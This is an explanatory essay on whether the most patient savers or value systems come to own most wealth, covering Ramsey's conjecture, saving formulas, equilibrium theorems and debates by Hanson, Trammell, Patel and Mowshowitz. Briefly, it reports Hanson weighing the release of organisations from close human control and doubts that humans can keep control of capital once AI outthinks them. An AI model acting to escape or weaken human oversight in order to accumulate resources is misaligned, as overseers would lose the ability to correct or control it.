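# Will the Most Patient Values Inherit the Long-Run Future?

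## The claim and the ideas behind it

Some owners of wealth spend whatever comes in, while others care more about the future and save most of it for decades, or for descendants and causes that will outlast them. If savings grow and nothing interrupts the process, the savers will in time own far more than the spenders, and the most far-sighted savers may end up with nearly everything. Economists first worked this out for families. Since about 2013, a handful of writers have applied the same reasoning to values and asked whether the aims of the most patient owners will eventually direct most of the world's resources.

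A value system here is a set of aims that resources can serve. A person, foundation, church, government or AI can hold one. The argument concerns value systems because people die, and the long-run outcome depends on whether the next holder of the money has the same aims.

### Discounting, interest and saving

The discount rate, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which an owner counts future satisfaction for less simply because it comes later. A patient owner has a low discount rate. Suppose an owner expects 100 units of satisfaction in 50 years. At a rate of 1%, the owner divides their weight by 1.01 for each year of delay, so the 100 units count as about 61 today. At 3% they count as about 23, and at zero they count as the full 100. Over a single year, rates of 1% and 3% give similar results (99 units and 97). Over two centuries, 100 units count as about 14 at 1% and about a quarter of a unit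 at 3%.

Valuing future satisfaction is different from valuing future money. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) that anyone who can freely borrow and lend at an interest rate r must value £1 today and £(1 + r) a year from now equally, since either can be exchanged for the other. The interest rate is the yearly return on invested resources, after inflation, and it is the same for patient and impatient owners. Their patience affects how much they choose to save at that rate.

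It does not show there cleanly, because people who expect to be richer later have another reason to prefer resources now. An extra unit will do less for them once they are richer. The economist Cowen, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, therefore splits the discounting of future goods into two terms, one for pure time preference (the ρ above) and one for the falling worth of extra consumption. The curvature of an owner's values, written θ, measures how fast that worth falls. Doubling an owner's consumption halves the worth of the next unit if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. If θ is 0, the worth never falls and the values are linear, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

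Ramsey found how these quantities fix the saving rate, the share of income that an owner invests instead of consuming. For an owner who lives off wealth at a steady interest rate, with a constant curvature above 1, the share of that income to save is

(r − ρ) / (θ × r).

With an interest rate of 5% and a curvature of 2, an owner who discounts at 1% saves 40% of income, and one who discounts at 3% saves 20%. If the more patient owner has a curvature of 4 instead, that owner also saves only 20%. An owner who is soon satisfied can therefore save at the same rate as an impatient one, which complicates any claim that patience alone decides who inherits. An owner whose discount rate exceeds the interest rate saves nothing, spends capital, then borrows, and in Ramsey's calculation sinks towards bare subsistence.

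Ramsey also had a reason for holding the discount rate constant. Suppose people in 1928 had discounted the next fifty years steeply and everything after that gently. They would have compared 2000 with 2050 at the gentle rate, but people in 2000 with the same values would make that comparison at the steep rate. People who discount this way make patient plans that later holders of their values will want to undo.

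The last quantity is the wealth share, the fraction of all wealth that one owner or value system holds. It can shrink even while the owner grows richer every year, if others grow richer faster. Economists say that a value system survives if its share does not shrink towards zero in the long run, so an owner whose values fail to survive in this sense can still live very well.

### The chain of steps

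With these terms the claim comes down to five steps:

1. Value systems differ in patience.
2. The holders of patient value systems save more of their income.
3. Savings earn a return, and the return, reinvested, earns more.
4. Wealth shares therefore shift, until the patient hold nearly everything.
5. Whoever holds the resources decides what the future contains.

Value systems observably differ in patience, both between people and within a single person. In a published paper, Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", but in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, he was content to discount the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that would remove the conflict, which is that the talk gave Ramsey's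 personal discount rate and the paper gave the rate proper to a society. If so, Ramsey held two value systems of very different patience, and his wealth would have depended on which one governed his spending.

Economists can model the steps from patience to wealth shares and find out where the model is wrong. Patient people save more, as *Disparate Savings Propensities and National Retirement Policy* puts it, "other things being the same", but curvature, discussed above, may not be the same. The paper also shows how politics can enter early. People with low discount rates save for old age and people with high ones reach it poor, so a society that supports everyone in old age should expect conflict between the two groups.

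The step from holding resources to deciding what the future contains is a claim about power, which no theorem about saving establishes. It requires that others respect the owners' property, that the owners can direct what they own, and that the aims behind the fortune do not change. The argument also has no ethical premise, so its conclusion that the patient will be in charge leaves open whether that would be good.

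### Where the argument came from

On the last page of his paper, Ramsey considered an economy in which families live for ever, each has its own constant discount rate, and the amount of labour is fixed. A family that discounts at less than the interest rate keeps raising its spending until it reaches what he called bliss, the highest satisfaction that any income could buy. Families that discount at more than the interest rate keep cutting their spending until they can cut no further. Society eventually settles into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". On the previous page, he had considered people who care nothing for their heirs, save when young and spend it all before they die. In that economy each class of savers holds a constant amount of capital and none ends up with all of it, so the result depends on families, or something else, carrying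 the same preferences across generations. Because bliss requires only a finite income, families with different degrees of thrift can reach it. Ramsey's conjecture, as economists now use the name, is the more specific claim that the most patient households end up owning all capital.

Few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found the paper convincing, and according to Gaspard's *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (2009), it was forgotten for about thirty-five years until growth theorists took it up in the 1960s. The conjecture was proved under restrictive conditions in the 1980s. In blog posts in 2013 and 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to values instead of households. The later post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), suggested that AI could preserve the distribution of resources at the time it arrives for a very long time. Robin Hanson, an economist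 at George Mason University, wrote about long views in 2018. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reopened the debate with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which argued that once machines can replace human labour, wealth will concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it. Much of the debate that followed was about automation and taxes, and little of it was about patience. For example, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, disputed the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy.

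Hanson's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias reach a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of saving. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he argues that organisms, nations, religions, firms and families have always competed to make the future resemble themselves, so the winners should be good at providing for the future. Yet financial returns have long been well above growth rates, which Hanson takes as strong evidence that people discount the future merely because it is distant. A group with a long view could invest a little at those returns and have much more influence later, and Hanson asks why so few groups do this.

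Hanson offers three explanations for today's neglect of the future. Genes may still set the discount rate. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so evolution would favour parents who discount the future by about half per generation, or between 2% and 3% a year for generations of 25 to 30 years. Or people may reason so badly about long plans, and steal so readily from any savings, that groups learned to put their efforts into conversion, fertility and war, where there is less to mismanage. Hanson leans towards the third explanation, that cultures learn slowly and have found ways to serve the long run in a few areas but no general method. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because the neglect is a passing phase if cultures are only slow, but lasts as long as genes set the discount rate if they are the cause.

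Hanson made the forecast in the next post, *Long Views Are Coming*. Human foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. Hanson argues that if competition continues long enough, it will produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively, and that these will come to dominate. He calls the date when that happens "Long View Day" and considers it one of the most important future dates.

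Ramsey's model leaves out differences in the ability to plan, since everyone in it carries out a saving plan perfectly. Hanson counts the low quality of long-term plans among the main obstacles to taking long views. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone can live comfortably off a fifty-year plan that will fail later. He would like to try using prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to hold long-range forecasters to account. Another obstacle is that the people who control organisations act on short-term views. If they cannot be brought to think far ahead, he would consider releasing some organisations from close human control and letting selection favour those with better long views. He admits he is wary of powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans, but fears that ruling them out would mean neglecting the future forever. All this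 is an argument from selection, without a model or dates, so it gives some reason to expect a direction of change but not a particular speed.

A later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, argues that the further ahead people look, the more they must attend to their competitors and the less to what they themselves want. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year but not several decades, and the same is true of a species with a small, lasting disadvantage. Patient value systems might therefore inherit the future only by giving up much of what made them worth holding.

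### Ownership, control and worth

Patel introduced the 2025 essay to his readers by predicting that the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up "controlling all the galaxies". The phrase combines the question of whether the patient come to own most wealth with the separate question of whether owning it lets them shape the future. People also tend to bring in a third question, whether such a future would be good, without saying so.

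The economic argument is strongest on ownership. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, published a hostile reply, *Dos Capital*, within days. It lists the essay's stated and unstated assumptions, but even he says of the inference from them to ever-growing inequality that "this is basic math". Trammell and Patel expect the earth to go to the patient, but also to those who start out richest, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves to keep saving.

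Mowshowitz disputes three assumptions about control: that humans will keep holding most capital, that they will still be able to make sensible decisions about it when AI systems far outthink them, and that everyone will respect private property without limit, even the ownership of galaxies. *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who likens relying on human property law in the face of superhuman AI to waving a crayoned claim of ownership at the sea. The comparison is more a taunt than an argument, but legal ownership does not guarantee control. Values can also have influence without much wealth behind them. The religions and nations Hanson discusses shaped later generations by converting people and raising children, with little need to outsave anyone, and a value system with a small share of wealth might do the same.

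Whether the outcome would be good depends on what patient people want, which could be very different things. A family bent on preserving its own name for ten thousand years is patient, and so is a charity that means to end disease. Hanson is nonetheless enthusiastic. He thinks the worst failing of people today is that they put a vast future at risk by ignoring it, and that rule by the far-sighted would end this neglect, even if they then fought over which direction to take. Whatever else they wanted, they would at least have reason to prevent extinction. The research group Forethought gives grounds for more caution about everything beyond that. Its *Convergence and Compromise* builds on an earlier essay's argument that a mostly-great future is a narrow target, like a small and distant island, so even patient people could miss it.

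## How a small difference in patience compounds

Ramsey's saving rate also determines how fast a fortune grows. An owner who earns r on every unit of wealth, and saves the share (r − ρ) / (θ × r) of that income, adds (r − ρ) / θ to each unit every year. At a steady return such an owner spends a constant fraction of wealth, so consumption grows as fast as the fortune does:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / θ.

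Economists call this the Keynes-Ramsey rule, because Ramsey derived it and John Maynard Keynes found a simple way to explain it. Groth (2013), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, gets it from the choice between spending now and spending later. Suppose an owner puts off spending one unit for a year. The owner loses what one more unit would have been worth at this year's level of consumption, and gains what 1 + r more units are worth at next year's level, divided by 1 + ρ for the delay. If the gain is larger than the loss, the owner should put off more, and if it is smaller, less. Under the best plan they are equal, so

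(worth of a further unit this year) / (worth of a further unit next year) = (1 + r) / (1 + ρ).

If r is four points above ρ, an extra unit of consumption must be worth about 4% less next year than this year. Consumption has to rise by about 4% to produce that drop if curvature is 1, but only by about 2% if curvature is 2. Owners with high curvature therefore start with higher spending and increase it more slowly, as Groth shows.

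The formula applies to owners who live off their wealth, earn a known return and plan over an infinite future. Wages, borrowing limits and risk would all complicate it. If two owners have the same curvature θ, their growth rates differ by the gap between their discount rates, divided by θ. This difference doesn't depend on the interest rate r, even if r changes from year to year.

### From 1% of the wealth to 99%

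Suppose two owners both have a curvature of 1, but one discounts at 1% a year and the other at 3%. *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of Econ-ARK notes by economists at Johns Hopkins University, gives the fraction of wealth that an owner spends each year as roughly r − (r − ρ) / θ, which equals ρ when θ is 1. The patient owner therefore spends 1% of wealth a year and the impatient owner 3%. Both earn the same return on the rest, so the ratio of the patient fortune to the impatient one grows by 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years.

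Suppose the patient owner starts with 1% of all wealth, a ratio of 1 to 99. The two fortunes become equal when this ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln(99) / 0.02, or about 230 years. Another 99-fold increase takes another 230 years and leaves the patient owner with 99%. The table shows both fortunes at a fixed return of 5%, starting from a combined 100 units.

| Year | Patient owner's wealth | Impatient owner's wealth | Patient owner's share |
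|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 100 | 55 | 730 | 7% |
| 200 | 3,000 | 5,400 | 36% |
| 230 | 9,900 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 300 | 163,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 460 | 98 million | 980,000 | 99% |

The absolute sums assume a 5% return for centuries, which would be hard for any economy to sustain, but the shares would be the same at any other return. After the first hundred years, the patient owner's share is still only 7%. Most of the change comes between the second century and the fourth.

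Some assumptions affect the length of the takeover much more than others. The starting share enters the formula only through a logarithm, so an owner who began with a millionth of all wealth would need about 690 years to reach half, three times the 230 years needed by an owner who began with 1%. The time is inversely proportional to the gap between the discount rates. If they differ by a fifth of a percentage point instead of two points, the 230 years become 2,300, and if they differ by a tenth of a point, 4,600. Doubling both owners' curvature doubles the time. "In the long run" can therefore mean a few generations or longer than recorded history, and the formula alone can't determine which.

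The return does not have to be fixed either. Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval (2013), in *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents*, studied a market with a fixed number of shares in a single asset that pays an uncertain dividend. Each owner has a curvature of 1 and in every period keeps a fixed fraction of their wealth invested, equal to their discount factor, 1 / (1 + ρ). The share price adjusts until every share has a holder, so the ratio between any two owners' holdings is multiplied each period by the ratio of their discount factors. In the paper's illustration, one owner keeps 95% of their wealth invested and the other 70%. If the more patient owner started with 1% of the shares, they would hold half in about 15 periods. Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval proved that less patient owners lose their holdings exponentially, however small the difference in patience.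 This does not require any owner to try to take over the market or to know how patient the others are.

Equally patient owners with the same curvature, by contrast, never gain on one another. Suppose two patient owners hold 20% and 10% of the shares and less patient people hold the other 70%. In the market that Beaumont and colleagues describe, the two patient owners end up with two thirds and one third. The less patient people lose their shares, but the larger patient owner keeps the same two-to-one lead over the smaller one for ever.

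The patient owner also overtakes the impatient one in wealth before doing so in consumption. When the two owners in the table are equally rich, the impatient one spends three times as much and so still directs three quarters of all consumption. The patient owner's spending catches up about 55 years later, once their fortune is three times as large.

### Falling behind while growing richer

In the table, the impatient owner's share falls from 99% to 1% even though that owner's wealth grows almost ten-thousandfold. An owner's wealth shrinks only if the owner's discount rate is above the interest rate. Econ-ARK calls such an owner "absolutely impatient", meaning that the owner deliberately spends so much now that spending must fall later. An owner who discounts at 3% is absolutely impatient at a return of 2% but not at 5%. At 2%, the two fortunes in the example would still become equal after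 230 years, but the patient owner's would have grown from 1 unit to about 10, while the impatient owner's would have shrunk from 99 to about 10.

*Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi 2019) describes both possibilities. At a fixed interest rate, households divide much as Ramsey's families did, except that the patient grow rich without limit instead of stopping at bliss. If returns fall as capital accumulates, the interest rate eventually drops below the discount rate of everyone but the most patient, and the others' wealth then shrinks in absolute terms as well as relative ones. The less patient shareholders above also decline in absolute terms, because the number of shares is fixed and a smaller proportion means fewer shares.

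Whether a shrinking share is a loss depends on what the owner wanted. If two owners start equally rich and differ only in patience, neither would swap plans with the other. The impatient one spends three times as much at first and continues to spend more for 55 years. Hayashi says this outcome wastes nothing and is fair in the narrow sense that neither would swap, but finds it troubling when the "household" is a family, since nobody chooses the family or generation they are born into. Later members of the impatient family live with a small share and took no part in the early spending. For a value system, the harm depends on whether its aims need a certain amount of resources or a certain proportion of them. A community that wants to feed its members and keep up its rituals may do very well on 1% of a vastly richer world's resources, but a movement that wants most of the world to live by its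 creed would not.

Trammell and Patel make the same distinction when they advise readers who care about their place in the future distribution and not just their absolute budget. They also suggest a minimum rate of spending to keep high savers from outgrowing everyone else. Under the formula, an owner who must spend 5% of their wealth a year cannot grow it faster than r minus 5%. American foundations already face a minimum of this size. Trammell and Patel expect it to become nearly meaningless under full automation, when interest rates would probably be many times higher. They are right about absolute growth, since at a return of 30% a foundation's wealth still grows by 25% a year. But the wealth of a rival with a curvature of 1 and a discount rate of 3% grows by 27%, and this gap of 2 percentage points is the same as it would be at a return of 5%.

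### When curvature differs as well

So far the owners have differed only in patience. Now suppose owner A discounts at 1% with a curvature of 3, and owner B discounts at 3% with a curvature of 1. A is more patient, but the value A gets from extra consumption also falls much faster as consumption rises. A's fortune grows at (r − 1%) / 3 and B's at r − 3%.

| Interest rate | A's growth | B's growth | Share of income A saves | Share of income B saves |
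|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | −1% | 17% | none; spends capital |
| 4% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 3% | 7% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 27% | 32% | 90% |

The wealth of A, the patient owner, grows faster than B's when the interest rate is below 4%, and more slowly when it is above. As the interest rate rises, the share of income that an owner saves approaches 1/θ, and the discount rate hardly affects it. A never saves more than a third of income, whatever the return. With a 30% return, A can expect to be much richer in a few years, when extra consumption will be worth little to A, so it makes sense to consume more today. A therefore spends about 20% of wealth a year, while B, for whom extra consumption keeps more of its value, spends 3%.

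When growth is very fast, satiating slowly matters more than having a low discount rate. At a 30% return, B would go from 1% of the wealth to half of it in under 27 years, while A would need about 345 years to do the same at 2%. If the return were low for most of history and then very high for a while, 27 years at 30% would undo everything A's consumption had gained on B's in 345 years at 2%.

Trammell made this point in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He compared a person who soon has enough of what capital can provide with one who never does, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. If both are rational, the second saves more and in the long run has most of the wealth. The argument does not require the second person to be more patient. The essay Trammell wrote with Patel is looser, listing among the heirs of the earth those who "are most patient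 (or act that way by saving a lot)". At high returns, B is one of those who act patient by saving a lot.

The r in the formula is a return in units of what the owner consumes, though, and Trammell warned in the same conversation that this may differ greatly from the rate at which machines multiply. One robot might become a hundred within a year while the price of robots collapses. Suppose a stock of robots grows by 30% a year while the price of each robot, measured in consumption, falls by 20%. The owner's real return is then 1.3 × 0.8 − 1, or 4%, and at that rate A and B tie.

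A small change in r breaks the tie. At 3.9% A slowly pulls ahead, and at 4.1% B does. *On the Impatience Foundations of Long-run Heterogeneity* calls the condition under which two unlike consumers can both keep growing an "implausible knife-edge", because it requires their preferences and the economy's technology to match exactly. Garleanu and Panageas say more generally that in standard models where owners live forever, almost any difference in preferences makes some fortunes grow faster than others, and one type of owner ends up dominating both wealth and consumption. So the argument for concentration still holds when curvature varies, but the winner is the owner with the highest value of (r − ρ) / θ, who is not always the most patient and can change when r does.

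### The owner who never spends

If the more patient owner wins when curvature is the same, the overall winner should be an owner who does not discount at all. With a curvature of 1 and a fixed return, an owner spends a fraction of wealth each year equal to the discount rate, ρ. An owner with a discount rate of 0.1% spends a thousandth of their wealth each year, and an owner with a discount rate of zero spends nothing.

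Spending nothing for ever is the worst possible plan, yet an owner who gives every future year equal weight can be led towards it. If the owner spends 0.1% of wealth a year instead of 1%, consumption starts at a tenth of the level but grows 0.9 percentage points faster, so it catches up after about 256 years and stays ahead for good. The owner will therefore prefer 0.1% to 1%, then 0.01% to 0.1%, and so on without end. Groth rules out never spending as a best plan because the owner would have "purchasing power left for eternity" that could have been used sooner. Econ-ARK concludes that a best plan exists only if the owner has some minimum amount of impatience.

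The economist Tjalling Koopmans called a related puzzle "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In his version, as explained in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005), a planner gives every person equal weight and the population grows forever. The planner can save now and run down the capital later in one great burst of consumption. The longer the planner waits, the more people can share it, so there is always a reason to wait longer and the burst never happens. Potužák, citing work by Olson and Bailey, likewise describes present consumption falling to a negligible level while the consumption of all income is postponed forever. According to Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, economists often use the paradox to argue that we must discount the future.

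This argument is weaker than it looks, because a zero discount rate is not enough to produce the paradox. In a growth model where the planner counts utility per head, without weighting it by population, Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which a best plan exists. The return on capital in that model falls as capital accumulates, so further saving eventually stops being worth the sacrifice. Curvature can also prevent the paradox when the return is fixed. With a curvature of 2 and a return of 5%, an owner who does not discount at all spends 2.5% of wealth a year and saves the rest of the income. Potužák notes that the paradox can also be avoided if there is a level of consumption beyond which more adds nothing, like Ramsey's bliss.

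Shiell's remedy is to reject any plan under which consumption ever falls, which removes the reason to save for a splurge. This would not help the owner with a curvature of 1 and a fixed return, because that owner's consumption rises every year under all the plans compared above.

When curvature is below 1, even owners who discount the future may have no best plan. One exists only if the discount rate ρ is greater than (1 − θ) × r, where θ is the curvature and r is the return. At a curvature of 0.5, the discount rate must be above 2.5% if the return is 5%, and above 15% if the return is 30%. An owner with linear values puts off all spending whenever the return is higher than the discount rate. The owners who gain most from very fast growth are therefore also the most likely to put off spending for ever.

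If an owner who never spends and the impatient owner from the first example both earn a return of 5%, the first owner's wealth grows by 5% a year and the second's by 2%. The patient owner's share therefore rises from 1% to half after about 150 years and to 99% after about 300. Throughout, the impatient owner does all the consuming. The patient owner holds the legal titles, decides which machines get built and keeps those resources from everyone else. But if the patient owner values happy lives, beautiful cities or anything else that has to be paid for out of consumption, owning 99% of the wealth has produced none of it. The owner could start spending at any time, but having that option doesn't advance those values unless the owner uses it.

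Real owners would probably not get this far. Groth mentions that a chance that the future won't arrive works like a higher discount rate. Someone who gives every year equal weight, but sees a 0.1% chance each year that the fortune will be lost to their cause, should therefore act like an owner who discounts at 0.1% and spend a thousandth of it a year. This gets some use out of the money and slows its growth very little.

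Other owners might want the accumulation itself, so reinvesting would not mean postponing what they want. In the conversation with Trammell and Imas, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to consume but would rather it built more data centres. Patel thought a few people like this would be enough, since their part of the economy grows faster than the rest. Imas replied that preferences do not usually work that way, because people get enough pleasure and then want admiration, and the rich have tended to build libraries. But he had no answer to Patel's point that a couple of exceptions might be enough.

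## What the economic theorems prove and assume

The growth formula takes the interest rate as given, but owners who save a great deal will usually lower it, because each extra machine tends to add less to output than the one before. The theorems on Ramsey's conjecture establish who owns the capital once saving and the interest rate have adjusted to each other. Most assume a fixed number of households that live for ever, a fixed amount of labour, and a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital. A household can stand for a family or a whole value system, as long as its aims never change.

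### Who owns the capital in a steady state

Ramsey looked for a steady state, in which nothing changes from year to year. Mitra and Sorger (2013) point out in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that his argument applies only to constant paths of consumption and wealth. It doesn't show that an economy starting anywhere else would reach the steady state.

In Ramsey's steady state, the thrifty families have stopped saving because they have reached bliss. If bliss is out of reach, every family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving, and the economy can't reach a steady state until the interest rate falls further.

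The economist Robert Becker proved the conjecture for steady states of this second sort in 1980. Households in his model foresee all future wages and interest rates correctly, treat them as beyond their control, and cannot borrow. Suen (2010), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, describes their behavior at a constant interest rate. A household accumulates wealth without end if the interest rate is above its discount rate, runs its wealth down to zero if the interest rate is below, and keeps its wealth constant if the two are equal. Nobody can accumulate without end in a steady state, so the interest rate can't be above anyone's discount rate. Somebody must own the capital, so the interest rate can't be below everyone's discount rate either. It therefore equals the lowest discount rate in the population, and the most patient household owns all the capital while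 the others live on their wages.

Curvature doesn't affect who wins here. In a steady state consumption doesn't grow, so (r − ρ) / θ must be zero for the owner of the capital, whatever θ is. If returns stayed high forever, a patient owner with high curvature could lose to an impatient one, but in Becker's economy returns fall until patience alone determines who wins.

Even if the most patient household owns all the capital, the others still earn wages. Suppose 100 households do equal work and capital earns a third of all income. Leaving aside wear and tear, the most patient household receives that third plus its own wage, or 34% of income, and the other 99 share the remaining 66%. Nobody adds to their savings in a steady state, so these are also the shares of consumption. Each of the 99 consumes about a fiftieth of what the owner does, and can do so indefinitely. However, how much they can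 consume depends on their wages. If labour earned a tenth of all income, the owner would have just over 90% of consumption, and if labour earned nothing, the owner would have all of it.

### When households can sell their future wages

Truman Bewley's *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982) drops the ban on borrowing. In its model, a finite number of immortal consumers trade across all future dates, so a consumer can sell future wages and spend the proceeds now.

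Suppose the interest rate has settled at 1%, and a household with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1 has no savings but earns one unit a year. At that interest rate, its future wages are worth about 100 units today. The household spends about 3% of that in the first year, nearly three times its wage, and borrows the difference. Its spending then falls by about 2% a year, dropping below its wage after about 55 years and to 15% of its wage after 150. The household still earns the same wage, but the rest goes to its creditors.

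Le Van and Vailakis (2001), in *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model*, prove that with unrestricted borrowing the consumption of everyone except the most patient tends to zero. They assume that extra capital eventually adds almost nothing to output. This puts a ceiling on total consumption, so if a household's share shrinks towards zero, its consumption must also shrink towards zero. In the growing economy of the earlier examples, a household could lose almost all of its share and still consume more every year.

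The proof doesn't require households to have the same curvature. When everyone trades freely, the outcome maximises a weighted sum of all the households' satisfaction, with a fixed weight for each. An extra unit of consumption must then add the same amount to the sum whichever household gets it, since otherwise moving it would raise the total. But discounting shrinks the impatient household's contribution a little more each year than the patient one's. To keep the two equal, an extra unit must become worth ever more to the impatient household, which happens only if that household consumes less and less.

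In Bewley's result, impatient households consume nothing after some date, whereas in Le Van and Vailakis's, their consumption approaches zero but never reaches it. Le Van and Vailakis attribute the difference to an assumption implicit in Bewley's proof, that an additional unit of consumption has only limited value even to someone who has nothing. They instead let that value rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Households that share the lowest discount rate all keep consuming a positive amount.

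In these models, the impatient become poor only if they can borrow against their future wages, under contracts that few real lenders could enforce. If the household is a family, its founders have borrowed against the wages of descendants who won't be born for a century. Courts today generally don't let people sell their labour for life, and heirs can usually avoid debts larger than the estate. Becker's model, which bans borrowing, is therefore closer to present law than models that allow it freely, and in his model the impatient keep their wages.

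### Whether the economy gets there

Becker's theorem leaves open whether an economy ever reaches the steady state. He and the mathematician Ciprian Foias studied that question in 1987, in a model where households make one decision per period. According to Mitra and Sorger, Becker and Foias proved that every household except the most patient must run out of capital infinitely many times, though it may own some in between.

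The capital stock might alternate between high and low forever, and wages would rise and fall with it. Even an impatient household has a reason to save for a while if its wage is high now and it expects a low one next period. Mitra and Sorger mention an example by Michael Stern in which the impatient never lose their capital for good, and another by Becker and colleagues in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Economists have also constructed paths on which the most patient household comes to own everything but the economy then fluctuates chaotically. Allowing a little borrowing doesn't rule out fluctuations. In an example from *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, households can borrow against their next two periods of wages, and the economy can still alternate between two states.

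Mitra and Sorger returned to Ramsey's continuous time, in which households can change their spending at any moment. They kept Becker's ban on borrowing and assumed that one household is more patient than all the others. Their model has a single steady state, and every possible path leads to it. From some finite date onwards, the most patient household owns all the capital. On no path could people have consumed more at one time without consuming less at another, whereas on some paths in the period-by-period model they could have.

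The difference arises because capital in continuous time can't jump from above its steady-state level to below it, and Mitra and Sorger show that it eventually stays on one side. Their version seems the more natural guide for a forecast over centuries, in which owners can revise their spending thousands of times.

Their theorem doesn't give the finite date, but an example shows how long the savings might last. If the earlier household, with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1, faces an interest rate of 1% and can't borrow, savings worth ten years of its wages last about 30 years. Savings worth 31 years of wages last about 50 years, and savings worth 170 years of wages last about a century. The household's spending falls gradually and reaches the level of its wage when the savings run out. The date is finite because the household earns a wage. Without one, it would have only its capital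 to live on and would stretch that out for ever, while its share shrank towards zero.

### Owners with other preferences

In all these models, a household discounts at the same rate whether it is rich or poor. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in the 1960s that people discount more steeply as they become better off, and Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey used a similar idea in a model with many households in 1984. Suppose household A's discount rate is 1% plus one percentage point for every unit it consumes a year, and household B's is 3% plus the same. At an interest rate of 4%, A stops accumulating capital when it consumes three units a year, and B stops when it consumes one. If each household's wages are lower than its consumption at that point, both own capital. A household that gets richer than this becomes impatient enough to spend the excess, and one that gets poorer becomes patient enough to save.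 A's greater patience therefore makes it richer than B, but A doesn't end up owning all the capital.

Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, explain that if everyone has the same preferences of this kind, they all end up equally rich, whatever they started with. Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people behave like this, because they see no tendency for wealthy people to accumulate less as they grow richer. Still, the idea doesn't depend on one particular formula. In Tabata (2023), *Comonotonic Allocation with Heterogeneous Agents and Non-Linear-Discounting Utility*, consumers vary their discounting with their consumption plans, and those who care more about the future end up with more savings. Tabata notes that with fixed discount rates, only one consumer saves.

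Suen's households differ from Becker's in another way, since they enjoy owning wealth as well as spending it. They may have come to treat accumulation as an end in itself, or they may want the status that wealth brings. In either case they may hold on to wealth even when the interest rate is below their discount rate. With a curvature of 1 and no growth, a household's wealth stays constant when

discount rate − interest rate = φ × (consumption / wealth),

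where φ measures how much it cares about owning wealth. If φ is 0.05 and the interest rate is 0.5%, a household that discounts at 1% keeps wealth worth ten years of its consumption, and one that discounts at 3% keeps two years' worth. If both earn the same wage, the patient one has about 84% of their joint wealth. Neither ever runs out, because the right-hand side grows without limit as wealth shrinks. This means that Suen's households value their last savings enormously. Households that liked wealth only mildly when poor might still spend everything.

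Suen's calculations give every household the same liking for wealth, and a stronger liking makes the distribution of wealth more equal. A household that liked wealth more than the others did would hold more of it, just as a more patient one does. Suen's result is therefore compatible with Patel's suggestion that a few people who love accumulation could end up with most of the economy.

Many people also discount inconsistently, giving the present extra weight over every later date. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, treat such a person as a series of selves, each of whom knows that the next will be tempted in the same way. With a curvature of 1, the person spends a fraction

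(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + β × δ)

of their wealth each year. Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β is the weight that the person gives to everything after the present, so a β of 1 means no bias. One owner still ends up with everything, namely whoever spends the smallest fraction. Someone with a δ of 0.99 and a β of 0.4 spends about 2.5% of wealth a year and loses to a consistent owner with a δ of 0.98, who spends 2%. A patient outlook is therefore of little use to owners who keep making exceptions for today.

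Drugeon and Wigniolle also study an economy without wages, in which the return on capital never falls. The losers' consumption can keep growing, but it becomes negligible next to the winner's. If curvature is below 1, a rise in the productivity of capital can change the winner from someone with little present bias to someone who has more present bias but cares more about the distant future. People who wrongly expect to stick to their plans save more than those who foresee their lapses if curvature is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

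Temptation can change which household ends up with all the wealth, or prevent any household from doing so. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús, 2016) describes a model in which households differ both in patience and in how strongly immediate consumption tempts them. In this model, wealth remains spread among several households, and the most patient may even consume less than the others if the others feel little temptation.

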